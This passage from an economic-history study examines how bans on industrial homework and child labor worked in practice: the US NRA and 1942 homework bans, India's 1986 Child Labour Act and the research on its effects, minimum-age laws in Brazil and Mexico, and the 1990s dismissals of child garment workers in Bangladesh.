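Not all of the 3,094 workers had previously done homework for the firm that took them in. Of the 93 firms that took people in, 63 recruited only their own former homeworkers, and the other 30 found about half of the workers elsewhere. Most of these outsiders had done homework for other firms.

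### Why men's clothing differed

Investigators heard practically no complaints of illegal homework in men's clothing, and Skinner gives much of the credit to the trade's union, which helped enforce the code.

Garment unions had been getting employers to sign agreements against homework since 1910, yet in 1933 almost all finishing in New York and Philadelphia was still done at home. Unlike the agreements, the code covered competitors without a union contract. Union members in the shops could also notice when coats left unfinished and came back finished, which a government inspector could easily miss on an occasional visit.

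The nature of the work also helped, because factories still needed experienced hand sewers. Manufacturers switched almost entirely to machine-made buttonholes and used machines for some of the felling, the stitching that holds down a coat's lining and seams. But no machine could yet do the more complicated work around the shoulders, neck and armholes. To save time, factories divided the hand sewing into simpler steps, often three, and gave the difficult sleeve linings to the best workers. The comparison covers only five industries, too few to tell how much of the 94 percent was due to the union and how much to continued demand for this skill.

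### Certificates in neckwear

In May 1934 Roosevelt ordered an exemption for homeworkers who had a disability that kept them from factory work, who had long lived by homework and were too old to change, or who had to stay at home to care for an invalid. With a certificate from the state labor department, they could continue working at home at factory pay rates and within factory hours.

Neckwear employers used this exemption heavily. The industry employed 2 percent of Pennsylvania's homeworkers in September 1933, but later employed more than 30 percent of those with certificates. Of the 23 neckwear firms in the study, 11 had workers with certificates. These firms had employed 501 homeworkers before the ban. They gave factory work to 215 people and had certificates for 138. One firm with 40 homeworkers gave factory work to six and got certificates for 30. Another gave factory work to 25 people,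 as many as it had employed at home, and also had 21 workers with certificates.

Many of these people may have been those the exemption was meant for, but a certificate could also serve as cover for others. In New York City, a member of the body that ran the artificial-flower code said it had received complaints that employers were pressing certificated workers to take more work than they could do themselves and pass the rest to neighbors and friends. The neighbors' work was illegal, but an inspector who checked the employer's list would find nothing wrong.

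States later wrote rules that made this harder. California's 1941 order for garment making limited a certificated homeworker's weekly load to what an average factory worker produced in legal hours. New Jersey's law of the same year capped a firm's homeworkers at a third of its number of factory employees. Buchanan lists these rules but gives no evidence of how well they worked.

### Parcel lockers in the flower trade

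Some artificial-flower makers gave out homework without certificates. One told an investigator that he regularly gave homework to his factory employees for their friends and relatives to do. The employees picked up the materials after work, several blocks from the factory. They later put the finished flowers in parcel lockers at subway stations, where the firm collected them. Other firms gave out work directly, or through contractors whose names they had not reported, although the code required it.

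This evasion also hurt firms that complied. Many flower makers had moved the work into their factories but kept the old homework piece rates, and both employers and workers agreed that nobody could earn a fair wage at those rates in eight hours. At home, a woman had been able to work longer and get help from her children and neighbors. Some former homeworkers now earned less in a factory than neighbors who were doing illegal homework with the whole family. Turnover was high, and this was the only trade in which many employers complained that homeworkers made poor factory workers.

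### Lost work is not all leakage

In jewelry, factories took in only 7 percent as many workers as had done homework before the ban, mostly because the work had disappeared rather than continued in secret. Five of the 15 jewelry firms had given out only their cheaper lines, to about 500 homeworkers. By the time the ban began, changes in women's dress and imports from Japan had cut demand so much that these people would have had little or no work anyway. Skinner did not trace who made the Japanese jewelry or in what conditions. Another firm had employed some 500 people to restring bead necklaces that had gone out of fashion. Its owner closed the business when the ban came and admitted that only homework wages had kept it going.

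In the tag trade, factory machines took over the stringing of standard tags, which families had done at home, while firms kept hand work for unusual tags. Some of the machines were already installed and others were new. Skinner thought firms would have adopted the machines without the ban, but that it may have made them do so sooner.

These details allow a rough upper limit on leakage. Of the 5,352 homeworkers, 2,258 had no counterpart in the factories. If all of them had continued the same work at home, the leakage rate would have been 42 percent. But about 500 jewelry workers would have lost their work even without the ban, so they should be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. The 500 necklace stringers also lost their work, and it did not reappear at home, so they should be excluded from the numerator only. That leaves 1,258 of 4,852 people, or 26 percent. Accounting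 for the tag machines would lower the figure further.

The limit applies only to these firms and depends on what they told investigators. The rate would be higher if it included illegal homework by people who had not been on a firm's list before the ban, or homework for small employers outside the study. Thirteen of the firms that had brought some work inside admitted that they still gave work to large numbers of homeworkers, and twelve of these firms did so with certificates. Other firms may have done the same without admitting it.

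The firms' lists also undercount the workers, because usually only one member of a household appeared on the payroll, though others helped. The 505 families included 1,211 workers, more than two per family. At least one member got a factory job in 241 families (48 percent), but only 277 of the 1,211 workers (23 percent) got one.

Part of the difference between those percentages counts as a success for the ban, because some of the workers were children. Of the workers whose ages the investigators learned, 187, about one in six, were under 16, and in most cases nobody wanted a factory to hire them.

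### What factory work was worth

Before the ban, the main homeworkers in 325 of the families earned a median of 14 cents an hour. Afterwards, 1,715 factory workers doing the same operations earned a median of 44 cents, according to payrolls from 48 of the firms. These were different groups of people, the codes had also raised factory pay, and the homeworkers' hours were estimated from how long they said a given amount of work took. But the gap was similar among 107 people who reported earnings from identical work in both places. Of these, 76 had made less than 25 cents an hour at home, and only 18 made less than that in the factory.

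Much of the gain came from higher piece rates. Factories paid double, and sometimes triple, what firms had paid for identical work at home. This gap also gave firms a reason to evade the ban. A flower manufacturer who used the parcel lockers could save half or more of his labor cost on each piece, as well as the cost of a workroom.

In 80 percent of the families that moved from homework to factory work, one person's factory wage exceeded what the whole family had earned from homework. Nine tenths of the workers who moved into factories said they had adjusted with little difficulty, and 79 percent preferred the factory. They mentioned higher pay, shorter hours and a home free of the "everlasting clutter" of work.

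These opinions come only from people who got factory jobs, and firms had chosen the most capable when they could. But age was less of a barrier than defenders of homework had claimed. Factories hired 26 percent of homeworkers aged 40 or over and 29 percent of those between 18 and 40. Many employers let mothers arrive late and leave early to fit the school day.

In the other 264 families, nobody got a place in the factory. Thirty-five of these families found other work. In 156, somebody could have taken a job but had not found one, which is unsurprising given the Depression. The remaining 73 families, 14 percent of the whole sample, said that nobody could go out to work, usually because someone needed care at home. Skinner suspected that some of them could have made arrangements for someone to do so. She concluded that the loss of homework had caused only 18 families to apply for public relief,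 partly because homework had paid so little. Few of the new applicants had earned more than $5 a week from it before the ban.

By the time of the interviews, 127 of the 277 people who had gone into factories had left or lost their jobs. The most common reasons were slack work and illness, and only 19 had failed to adjust or to earn the code wage. Eight lost their jobs because the firm returned to homework as soon as the Supreme Court ended the codes.

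### The federal bans of 1942

Unions and some states tried to preserve the bans after 1935. Within months the men's clothing union wrote a ban on homework into its contracts in New York and Baltimore, and New York's neckwear union did the same. In May 1936 New York State's industrial commissioner banned homework in men's and boys' clothing. As with earlier state bans, however, these measures could not bind manufacturers in other states.

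National regulation returned with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, later raised. The Act covered homeworkers, which in principle removed the reason to send work home for lower pay, but the government again had to rely on records of hours that nobody had watched. From 1942 the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division banned most homework in seven industries: women's apparel, jewelry, knitted outerwear, gloves and mittens, buttons and buckles, handkerchiefs, and embroideries. As under the NRA, some people who were too old or disabled for factory work, or who were caring for an invalid, could get certificates allowing them to work at home.

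The Division defended the bans as a way to enforce the minimum wage. An embroidery firm challenged them, but the Supreme Court upheld them in *Gemsco v. Walling* in 1945. Sixty years earlier, New York's judges had asked how making cigars in one room could hurt anybody in the next. In *Gemsco*, the harm was to factory workers' pay, because employers who underpaid homeworkers could undercut firms that paid the minimum.

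### The right to work at home

The bans lasted about forty years before they came under serious attack. Much of the attention went to women in rural Vermont who knitted hats and sweaters at home for small firms. Their supporters argued that the women had chosen the work, lived far from any factory and had children to look after. They said the government should not forbid an honest job because of where someone did it. They also pointed out that the minimum wage still applied at home, and that most other industries could legally use homework. If some employers cheated, they said, the government could prosecute them without punishing everyone else.

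Garment unions, led by the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, replied that such prosecutions would be rare. A homeworker paid by the piece might not know her hourly wage, and a woman afraid of losing the work would sign whatever record of hours her employer wanted. Factories that paid properly would then lose orders to firms that did not. The unions worried less about Vermont knitters than about immigrant women sewing in New York and Los Angeles, where the change would make homework easier to hide.

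The NRA studies support parts of both arguments. The failure in lace is strong evidence for the unions, because that industry had set rates, required records and made a serious effort to make them work. But it happened during desperate unemployment, when families would accept almost anything. The 73 families with nobody free to take an outside job support the knitters' claim that a ban takes away some people's only chance of earning. Neither study covered workers who had other choices and still preferred to knit at home.

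The Reagan administration proposed in 1981 to end all seven bans, but then lifted only the one on knitted outerwear. The union sued, and in 1983 a federal appeals court restored the ban because the Labor Department had not properly considered alternatives or explained its decision. The department lifted it again in 1984, this time requiring employers to obtain a certificate before giving out homework. In 1988 it extended this system to gloves and mittens, buttons and buckles, handkerchiefs, embroideries and non-hazardous jewelry work, effective January 1989. It kept the ban on homework in women's apparel.

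*Employment of Homeworkers in Certain Industries*, Part 530 of the Code of Federal Regulations, still contained these rules in a copy checked for updates on June 26, 2026. Its section *Restriction of homework* prohibits work in a home in the seven industries unless each worker has a special certificate. It exempts sheltered workshops and employers certified under the newer system, who do not need to show that a worker is disabled or tied to the home. Under *Homeworker Employer Certificates*, a certificate lasts two years, and the permitted work excludes hazardous operations such as soldering or using industrial glues. An employer in these industries who gives out homework without a certificate can face a court injunction and the other penalties in the Fair Labor Standards Act.

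Inspectors can start from the name and address on the certificate, as they could from the list of outworkers in Britain after 1891, but they have no such record of an employer who never applies.

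## India's child labor law of 1986

India's Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 forbade employers in listed trades to hire children under 14, but families could still put their own children to work in the family business at any age, including at home. The American bans of 1942, by contrast, had prohibited certain kinds of paid work in the home.

Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020), in *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, conclude that more children worked than would have without the Act. If they are right, the law increased child labor overall rather than just moving some of it into work the law didn't cover. Their study is the most detailed attempt to measure the effects of a child labor ban in a poor country, and it deserves a close look because people often cite it as proof that such bans backfire.

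### What the Act covered

India had child labor laws before 1986, but government committees had reported that officials enforced them weakly. The constitution of 1950 barred children under 14 from factories, mines and other hazardous employment, as Bharadwaj and colleagues note in an online appendix. The 1986 Act set one age limit for a list of occupations and processes, including work in mines, foundries and ports, weaving on hand and power looms, construction, car repair, garment production, and the making of matches, explosives, soap and beedis (hand-rolled cigarettes).

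The Act largely exempted farm work. In trades not on the list, employers could still hire children but had to give them an hour's rest after three hours of work, and could not have them work overtime or between 8 p.m. and 7 a.m. Family businesses were exempt from these limits too. Most child work therefore fell outside the ban. According to the 2015 draft of the study, only 8 percent of working children aged 10 to 13 were in the banned occupations in 1983, and two thirds did unpaid work, mostly for their own families.

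An employer who broke the ban faced a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, three months to a year in prison, or both. A child working for pay earned less than 4 rupees a day in 1982 prices, so even the lowest fine came to several years of a child's wages. But few employers paid it. From 1990 to 1993, state inspectors made 60,717 inspections and found 5,060 violations, of which 772 led to convictions, according to Human Rights Watch figures quoted in the working-paper version of *Perverse Consequences* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2013).

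Some factories used the law's exemption for families by giving work to adults, who took it home for their children to do. Others evaded the law. A newspaper reported in 1994 that a false certificate of age cost 100 rupees. In one village, inspectors of the beedi trade found a woman and her daughter whose output was recorded in the passbook of a man who had died years before. These reports show that both practices existed, but nobody counted how many children were involved.

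### How a ban could put more children to work

The argument that a ban can backfire starts from a model by the economists Basu and Van in *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998). They assume that parents would rather not send their children to work, and do so only when the adults in the family earn too little for the family to live on. The children then work only as much as it takes to fill the gap. Basu and Van also assume that employers can use either adults or children, though a child gets less done in an hour.

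Under these assumptions, the same village can settle into either of two states. If all the children work, labor is plentiful and wages are low, so parents cannot live on their own earnings and need their children's. If no children work, employers have to compete for adults, wages are higher, and parents can keep their children at home. A ban that everyone obeys could move the village from low wages to high ones, and families would then have little reason to break it. This works only if adult wages rise enough; otherwise, the ban takes away income that poor families need.

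Basu (2005) asked what happens when employers do not all obey. An employer who hires a child runs some risk of a fine, and since he could hire an adult instead, he will take the child only at a wage low enough to make up for that risk:

child's wage = (γ × adult's wage) − (p × D)

Here γ is the fraction of an adult's work that a child does in an hour, p is the chance that inspectors catch the employer, and D is the fine, reckoned per hour of child work. The family needs

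hours of child work = (subsistence − adult earnings) ÷ child's wage

Suppose the adults in a family earn 20 less than it needs, and an hour of a child's work is worth 2 to an employer. Without a ban the child earns 2 an hour and works 10 hours. If the expected fine is 0.4 an hour, the wage falls to 1.6 and the child has to work 12.5 hours to bring home the same 20. (Basu counted how many children a family sends out to work rather than their hours, but the logic is the same.)

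When many families respond this way, the extra labor in turn pushes down everyone's pay. If the adults now earn 1 less and the child's wage falls to 1.5, the family is 21 short and the child must work 14 hours.

Stricter enforcement increases the hours a child works until the expected fine is high enough to end the work. Ignoring the later rounds, an expected fine of 1 an hour halves the child's wage and doubles the hours to 20. At 1.5, the child would have to work 40 hours. At 2, no employer would pay a child anything, so the work stops, but the family is still 20 short. When a firm compares costs to decide whether to move its work, a higher penalty makes breaking the law less attractive. Here the child absorbs the penalty through lower pay, so the employer has no reason to stop until the child's wage reaches zero.

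This result depends on the fixed target. Parents a little above subsistence might decide that 1.6 an hour is not worth a missed day of school, and the same wage cut would then reduce child work. Theory cannot establish how many families would respond each way.

The Indian Act covered only some trades, so its effect depends on how freely workers can move between trades. If they can move freely, children leave the workshops for farms, adults leave the farms to take their places, and the amount of child work stays the same. The leakage rate is then 100 percent. But adults from farms may lack the skills or the family and caste connections needed to get workshop jobs. In that case they cannot replace the children, some children stay in the workshops at lower pay, and their siblings have to start working, probably on farms, where anyone can find work. Bharadwaj and colleagues show that total child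 work can then rise.

### Comparing children by the ages of their siblings

To test this, the study uses India's National Sample Survey, which covered a large cross-section of households in 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94. The main analysis includes more than 357,000 children aged 6 to 13. The survey recorded each child's main activity over the past year, and the study counts both paid work and unpaid work on a family farm or in a family business, but not housework.

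The share of children aged 10 to 13 whose main activity was work fell from 11.6 percent in 1983 to 6.7 percent in the two later surveys, while the share who mainly attended school rose from 61 to 73 percent. The study's claim is therefore that child work would have fallen further without the Act.

The simplest check is to compare children under 14 with those aged 14 to 17, whom the ban did not cover. In the 2015 draft, work fell 2.6 percentage points less among the younger children. But fewer of them worked at the start, so their rate had less room to fall. If work had dropped by a third in both groups, from 30 to 20 percent among the older children and from 12 to 8 percent among the younger, the same method would show a 6-point rise among the younger children relative to the older ones, even though the ban had not caused it.

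Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rely more on a comparison between children of the same age. For example, one 11-year-old might have a 12-year-old brother and another a 15-year-old brother. Either brother might be working, but the Act lowers only the 12-year-old's wage. If Basu's model is right, the 12-year-old's family loses income, and his 11-year-old sibling is more likely to have to work. Because the Act might also have changed which siblings worked, the study groups children by whether they had a sibling aged 10 to 13, regardless of whether that sibling worked.

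| Children aged 10 to 13 whose main activity was work | 1983 | 1987–88 and 1993–94 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a sibling aged 10 to 13 | 10.5% | 6.2% | −4.3 points |
| Without one | 12.6% | 7.1% | −5.5 points |

The raw difference between the two changes is 1.2 points. After adjusting for family size, the ages of all siblings, the education of the head of the household and other characteristics, Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.9 points, or about 8 percent of the share who worked before the ban. For children aged 6 to 9, the effect was 0.4 points, which was an increase of a quarter because so few children that young had worked before the ban.

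School attendance fell by 3.1 points among the 6- to 9-year-olds who had such a sibling, relative to those who did not. Among the 10- to 13-year-olds it fell by 0.8 points, an estimate only weakly distinguishable from zero. The drop for the youngest is more than four times as large as the rise in their work and housework combined, so most of those who left school must have done something the survey did not count as either. Poorer parents may have been unable to pay for school, or something unrelated to the Act may have kept these children at home.

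Bharadwaj and colleagues could study wages only for the small minority of people who reported any. They found that the wages of children under 14 fell by 7.8 percent relative to those of older people up to the age of 21. Among those aged 10 to 17, the relative fall was 4.3 percent, and they could no longer rule out chance. The survey recorded no wage for children on family farms, so nobody knows whether the value of their work fell too.

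### Did work move, or did it grow?

The Act could have shifted children from banned trades to exempt ones, or it could have raised the number of children at work. Later papers tend to treat these as the same effect. For example, *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance* (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, 2022) summarizes the Indian result as a shift of child labor from banned sectors to others.

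The 2015 tables do not show such a shift. If children had moved, work in the banned occupations should have fallen among those under 14 compared with older children, but it rose by 0.4 points. In the sibling comparison it did not change. Factory work moving into homes does not explain this. The study classified all work in a family business as exempt, so a child who stopped rolling beedis in a workshop and began rolling them at home would have lowered the banned total and raised the exempt one. The newspapers and Human Rights Watch reported such moves, but either the moves were too few to show up in a national survey or other children took the vacant places.

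The study reports extra work outside the banned trades by children who might otherwise not have worked. In the sibling comparison, unpaid work, mostly in the child's own household, accounted for 0.7 of the 0.9 points. The 2013 version, which divided work into agriculture and everything else, shows the larger increase in agriculture. In the comparison by age, however, paid work accounted for 1.9 of the 2.6 points. Both methods place most of the increase in exempt work, but their results differ on whether employers or parents were using the children.

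On these estimates, the Act removed no work from the banned trades, so a leakage rate can't be calculated for it. A ban can fail even when no work moves elsewhere.

### How well the result holds up

The sibling comparison assumes that without the Act, work would have fallen by the same number of points in both groups of children. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that children of the same age were equally likely to work beforehand, so neither group had more room to fall. But the table above shows that the two groups started 2 points apart. The proportional falls were close, at 41 percent for children with a sibling aged 10 to 13 and 44 percent for the rest. If both rates had fallen by 44 percent, the first group would have ended at 5.9 percent instead of 6.2, so the effect attributed to the Act would be 0.3 points instead of 1.2. These are raw figures, and the adjustments might change them,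 but much of the effect seems to depend on whether one assumes equal falls in points or in proportion, and both assumptions are reasonable. One survey before the ban is not enough to tell which fits better.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by the mechanism. In 1983, about 12 in 100 children with a sibling aged 10 to 13 had a sibling under 14 who worked, and about a third of working children that age were paid. So roughly four in 100 had a sibling whose wages the Act could have cut. For 0.9 more children per 100 to be working, one in four or five of those families would have had to send another child to work to make up for a wage cut of around 8 percent.

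Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that some children were already working part of the week and needed only a few more days for work to become their main activity. But they also estimate that days worked rose by an average of 0.06 a week, the same increase as if 0.9 percent of children had started working about six and a half days a week. That seems like more than a few extra days per child, although families' answers were crude, and most reported that a child worked either no days or all seven. Bharadwaj and colleagues also note that the Act's limits on hours may have made children more expensive to hire in legal trades, which would have spread the wage cut more widely.

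Other checks support the study. When Bharadwaj and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the ban had begun between the two later surveys, they found no effect. They also found none for children whose siblings were too young to work or old enough to work legally. The increase was larger in poorer families, as the model predicts.

The effect was also 1.4 points larger in states with more inspections per child in the banned trades, and absent in the others. This is the most distinctive prediction of Basu's model, since under almost any other theory, inspections should reduce child work. However, the estimate is only marginally significant. The inspection figures also come from 1997 to 2005, several years after the last survey, so officials may have sent inspectors to states where child labor had persisted.

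Several conclusions also shifted as the study went through its versions.

| | 2013 working paper | 2015 draft | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, under-14s against older children | Up 1.7 to 1.9 points | Up 2.6 points | Up |
| Work, ages 10 to 13, by siblings' ages | Up 0.8 points | Up 0.9 points | Up |
| Child wages against older workers' | Down 4 to 10%, depending on the ages compared | Down 7.8% | Down |
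| Schooling, by siblings' ages | Down for ages 10 to 13 | Down mainly for ages 6 to 9 | Down for younger children only |
| Effect on households | Worse off | Slightly fewer assets and a slightly poorer diet | No economically meaningful change |

The 2013 version also reported that wages had fallen mainly in manufacturing, where most of the banned trades were. That would have been good evidence for the model, but the 2015 draft dropped the comparison because children in the banned occupations had become much less likely to report a wage. Bharadwaj and colleagues still described households as worse off in 2016, but later removed that claim. Every version found that work rose relative to the comparison groups.

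The evidence that the Act failed to reduce child work is much stronger than the evidence that the Act increased it. Enforcement was weak and only 8 percent of working children were in the banned trades, which would be enough to explain a failure without Basu's model.

### A higher minimum age in Brazil

Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16 on December 16, 1998. The law was broader than India's because it set one age for work in general instead of listing trades. It did not apply to children who already had jobs. A child who turned 14 at the start of that December could legally take a job, but one who turned 14 at the end of the month had to wait two years. Researchers could therefore compare children born days or weeks apart, who should otherwise be alike. This method, called regression discontinuity, avoids most of the doubts about trends that apply to the Indian study.

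Studies of Brazil's child labor ban disagree about its effects. *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor* (Bargain and Boutin, 2021) found no overall effect on whether 14-year-olds worked in the following year. An earlier version of the paper also reported no shift toward less visible kinds of work. Two previous papers by Piza and Souza found that the ban reduced work among boys. *The Causal Impacts of Child Labor Law in Brazil* (2016) compared changes over time between groups and found that boys' participation fell by 4 percentage points, with no effect on girls. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of a Child-Labor Ban* used birthdays and found that boys' paid work fell by 4 percentage points, or 27 percent.

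The two teams used the same household survey to answer different questions. Piza, Souza and colleagues (2022), in *The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban*, explain that Bargain and Boutin counted both paid and unpaid work, by girls and boys, in rural and urban areas. Bargain and Boutin also left out about 16 percent of the sample, including children who were not sons or daughters of the head of the household. Piza and Souza looked at paid work because they reasoned that a ban would hardly affect a child helping on the family farm. Almost 80 percent of working 14-year-olds in rural areas were unpaid, and more than half of the girls with paid jobs in towns were domestic workers in other people's homes, where inspectors seldom go.

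With the larger team, Piza and Souza confirmed that the law had no measurable effect on children as a whole. Among urban boys, paid work fell by 35 percent and the share who attended school without working rose by 10 percent. Four years later, at 18, these boys were still almost 20 percent less likely to have a paid job, though the researchers found no lasting difference in wages or education.

Choosing the group in which a law is most likely to work is reasonable, but it also makes it easier to find an effect by chance. But the null result is also uncertain. Bargain and Boutin give a confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.03. If those figures are shares of children, as their size suggests, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 3, a range that includes Piza and Souza's 4-point fall.

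Most of the fall among urban boys was in informal work. Leakage would have had the opposite effect, with boys shut out of registered firms moving to unregistered ones. It isn't clear why employers who ignored other labor laws would have followed this one. Not all registered firms complied, either. Official records for 1999 list 14- and 15-year-olds in formal jobs, and only about a third of them had started before the law changed.

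Bargain and Boutin did find signs that child work fell by about 4 points in Brazilian states with above-median inspection rates. In India, heavier inspection went with more child work. Basu's model fits both results if Brazilian inspection was strict enough to make hiring children pointless, or if few of the families were close to subsistence. But a model that fits opposite results this easily is hard to refute, and neither country's data are good enough to show which side of the turning point that country was on.

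### Penalties in Mexico, and a test in 59 countries

In June 2014 Mexico raised the minimum working age in its constitution from 14 to 15 but set no new penalties. A year later it amended its labor law to add heavy fines and prison terms of one to four years for employers, limit the hours of older teenagers, and require people under 18 to finish compulsory schooling before working.

Kozhaya and Martínez Flores compared children born in the second half of 2000, who were still 14 when the labor law changed, with those born in the first half, who were already 15. The younger group became 1.2 percentage points less likely to work, a fall of 16 percent, and 2.2 percentage points more likely to be in school. Most of the decrease was in paid jobs in manufacturing and services, and older siblings did not take up the work. The 2014 constitutional change had not significantly reduced child work.

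This suggests that penalties matter more than the age written in the law. The government did enforce them. Between June 2015 and June 2017, federal inspectors made 245,019 inspections and removed children under 15 from work in 7,748 cases. But the 2015 law introduced several rules at once, and the schooling requirement may explain part of the effect. Kozhaya and Martínez Flores think India's result differed because its ban covered only some sectors, so families could send their children to work in others.

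Most minimum ages are probably closer to Mexico's first step. In 2012 Edmonds and Shrestha published a test of such laws using household surveys from 59 low-income countries. If employers respect a minimum age of 15, for example, the share of children who work should jump at the fifteenth birthday. They found no jump, which suggests that the laws had little influence on who worked. The test would miss a law that changed conditions for children on both sides of the birthday, for instance by lowering the wages of everyone who looked young. The result therefore neither supports nor rules out the effect that Bharadwaj and colleagues describe.

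### The family exception after 2016

In 2016, India's parliament amended the Act to ban children under 14 from all occupations, rather than only certain trades. The amendment also barred those aged 14 to 17 from hazardous occupations and raised the penalties. But children under 14 may help in a family business, including one owned by an aunt or uncle, after school and during holidays if the work isn't hazardous. The law also makes an exception for child performers.

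Defenders of the family exception argued that children learn trades by helping their parents and that poor families need the help. Critics replied that it legalizes child labor in the setting where most children work. An inspector who finds a 12-year-old at a sewing machine in a private house now has to find out who owns the business, how the owner is related to the child, and whether the child was at school that morning. American inspectors had failed at the simpler task of determining how many hours a lace worker sewed at home. No study comparable to the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues has measured the amendment's effects.

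The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, and UNICEF, its agency for children, estimated in 2025 that 138 million children worldwide were in child labor in 2024, including 54 million in hazardous work. The total for 2020 was 160 million. Both totals may be much too low if parents worldwide hide their children's work as often as Lichand and Wolf's findings suggest parents in Côte d'Ivoire do.

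About 61 percent of the 138 million children worked in agriculture, 27 percent in services such as domestic work and street selling, and 13 percent in industry, which includes mining. In the 2020 estimates, 72 percent worked within their own families. A ban on hiring children in factories and mines can therefore cover only a small part of child labor, even if every employer obeys it. Foreign buyers who make their suppliers dismiss children can affect only the part of industry that exports.

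## Children removed from export work in Bangladesh and Sialkot

In the 1990s, two export industries in South Asia came under foreign pressure of this kind. Clothing factories in Bangladesh dismissed their child workers, and schools opened for some of the children afterwards. Football makers around Sialkot, Pakistan, agreed to move stitching from village homes to centers that inspectors could visit, with schooling planned from the start. People often cite the Bangladeshi case as a warning that threats to ban imports drive children into worse work. The warning has some basis, but its best-known statistic came from the employers, and nobody has shown where most of the children went.

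### The dismissals in Bangladesh

In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin introduced the Child Labor Deterrence Act in the United States Congress to ban imports of goods made by children under 15. Congress never passed it, but the Bangladeshi clothing industry had reason to worry. According to UNICEF's *State of the World's Children* (1997), 60 percent of the industry's products, worth some $900 million, went to the United States in 1994. In December 1992 American television showed children in Bangladeshi factories sewing clothes for Wal-Mart, and American campaigners later threatened a boycott.

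Factories began to lay children off, or to hide them when American buyers visited. *Thank You Mr. Harkin, Sir!*, by the photographer and writer Shahidul Alam, describes an under-age worker, Saleha, who hid under tables and spent two or three hours at a time locked in a toilet or out on a hot roof. According to UNICEF, the largest wave of dismissals came after Harkin reintroduced his bill in 1993.

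Bangladeshi law already set a minimum age of 14 for factory work, but employers could safely ignore it. Even in 2001, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bangladesh* counted only 110 inspectors for about 180,000 registered factories and other establishments, and found no penalties for breaking the child labor laws. Employers also saved money by hiring children, whom Alam found working for 500 taka a month (about $12) when the legal minimum for a factory helper was 930 taka. But the bill threatened more than half of the industry's sales, so even a small chance of it passing could outweigh a saving of 430 taka a month on each child.

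### The agreement of July 1995

After two years of negotiations, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association signed an agreement with UNICEF and the ILO on July 4, 1995. The association's members were to remove all children under 14 from their factories within four months and hire no more. The children would go to special schools run by local voluntary organizations and receive 300 taka a month, about $7, in place of their wages. The factories would also be monitored. The three signatories shared the cost, and the association promised about $1 million.

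The agreement bound only the association's members, so it did not cover thousands of other workshops, including any to which a member quietly subcontracted an order. Bangladesh also had no specific child labor law for farms or private homes, where most working children were. The Department of Labor observed in 2001 that officials seldom enforced the child labor laws outside the garment export industry, which suggests that the monitoring changed conditions in the factories it reached.

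Many of the dismissed children got nothing from the agreement. Only registered children could enter the schools, and few factory owners had admitted to employing children. Other children had lost their jobs before registration began. When Alam wrote, the program had registered 10,547 children, of whom 8,067 had enrolled in school.

Some children who could have enrolled had good reasons to stay at work. The stipend replaced 60 percent of the lowest wages but a much smaller share of higher ones. Sabeena, a 13-year-old machine operator, earned 2,200 taka a month with overtime and supported her family. The special schools also taught only up to the fifth grade, which she had already finished. She studied with a private tutor, starting at eleven at night.

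A boy named Shahjahan attended one of the schools and also worked in a tailoring shop from nine to eleven in the morning and from half past two until ten at night. He counted as a success for the program, but he worked nine and a half hours a day in a shop it did not cover.

Factories also had no reliable way to tell a child's age, because Bangladesh did not register births. They judged by size, keeping tall girls like Saleha and turning away smaller children, some of whom may have been small because they were malnourished.

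### Where did the 50,000 children go?

Factories dismissed an estimated 50,000 children. According to a separate finding, some of them ended up breaking stones, hustling on the streets or working as prostitutes. The familiar version of the story combines the two, as if all 50,000 had ended up in such work.

The figure of 50,000 goes back at least to October 1994, when the garment employers said in a press release quoted by Alam that 50,000 children had lost their jobs because of the Harkin bill. The employers wanted the bill dropped, so they had a reason to choose a high figure. UNICEF later gave the same number as an estimate and said it was about 75 percent of all the children in the industry. It put the 1992 total at between 50,000 and 75,000.

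A UNICEF worker confirmed to Alam that "the jobs went overnight", so there is little doubt that factories dismissed many children, but the number is much less certain. Subtracting the 10,547 registered children from the 1992 total doesn't give the number dismissed, partly because owners hid some of the children who remained. Also, anyone who was 11 or older in 1992 had turned 14 by the end of 1995, so the number of child workers would have fallen steeply once factories stopped hiring children, even if they had dismissed nobody.

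The finding about what the children did next comes from follow-up visits by UNICEF, the ILO and local voluntary organizations. UNICEF reported that the visitors found children in stone-crushing, street hustling and prostitution, all more dangerous than sewing. Elsewhere in the same report, UNICEF said that a study sponsored by international organizations had traced "some of these children", some of whom were in unsafe workshops at lower pay or in prostitution. UNICEF did not say how many children were traced, how many were in each kind of work, or how the researchers chose whom to visit.

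Alam mentions the same visits and lists stone-crushing and street hustling, but not prostitution. His own interviews suggest a wider range of outcomes. Some boys had found jobs in welding shops and bicycle factories. Girls usually stayed at home to do housework and look after smaller children, and many married early to ease their families' money problems. Visitors could easily have found children breaking stones in the open and missed these girls. Children in prostitution would have been harder to find than either group.

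Both UNICEF and Alam describe children who were worse off after losing their jobs. Moyna, a ten-year-old orphan, had supported herself and her grandmother, and after she lost her job both had to depend on relatives. These accounts are good evidence that sudden dismissal can push children into worse work, but they don't show how often this happened. Basu's model of poor households, discussed in connection with India's 1986 law, predicts that many families that lost a child's wages would send a child to look for other work. To measure how many did, researchers would have needed to record the children's names before the dismissals and interview a random sample of them again some months later.

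National statistics could not have settled the matter either. A 1995 government survey put the number of working children aged 5 to 14 at 6.6 million. Even if all 50,000 dismissed children had found other jobs, they would have made up less than 1 percent of that total, too few to detect in a national survey.

The threat of a ban also led to the 1995 agreement, which put some 8,000 children in school. An ILO official doubted that this was worth the millions of dollars it had cost, and thought that a child who spent those years in the factory might have become an operator, with better pay and some savings. Nobody has published a comparison of former pupils and other garment workers that would test this.

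### From village homes to stitching centers

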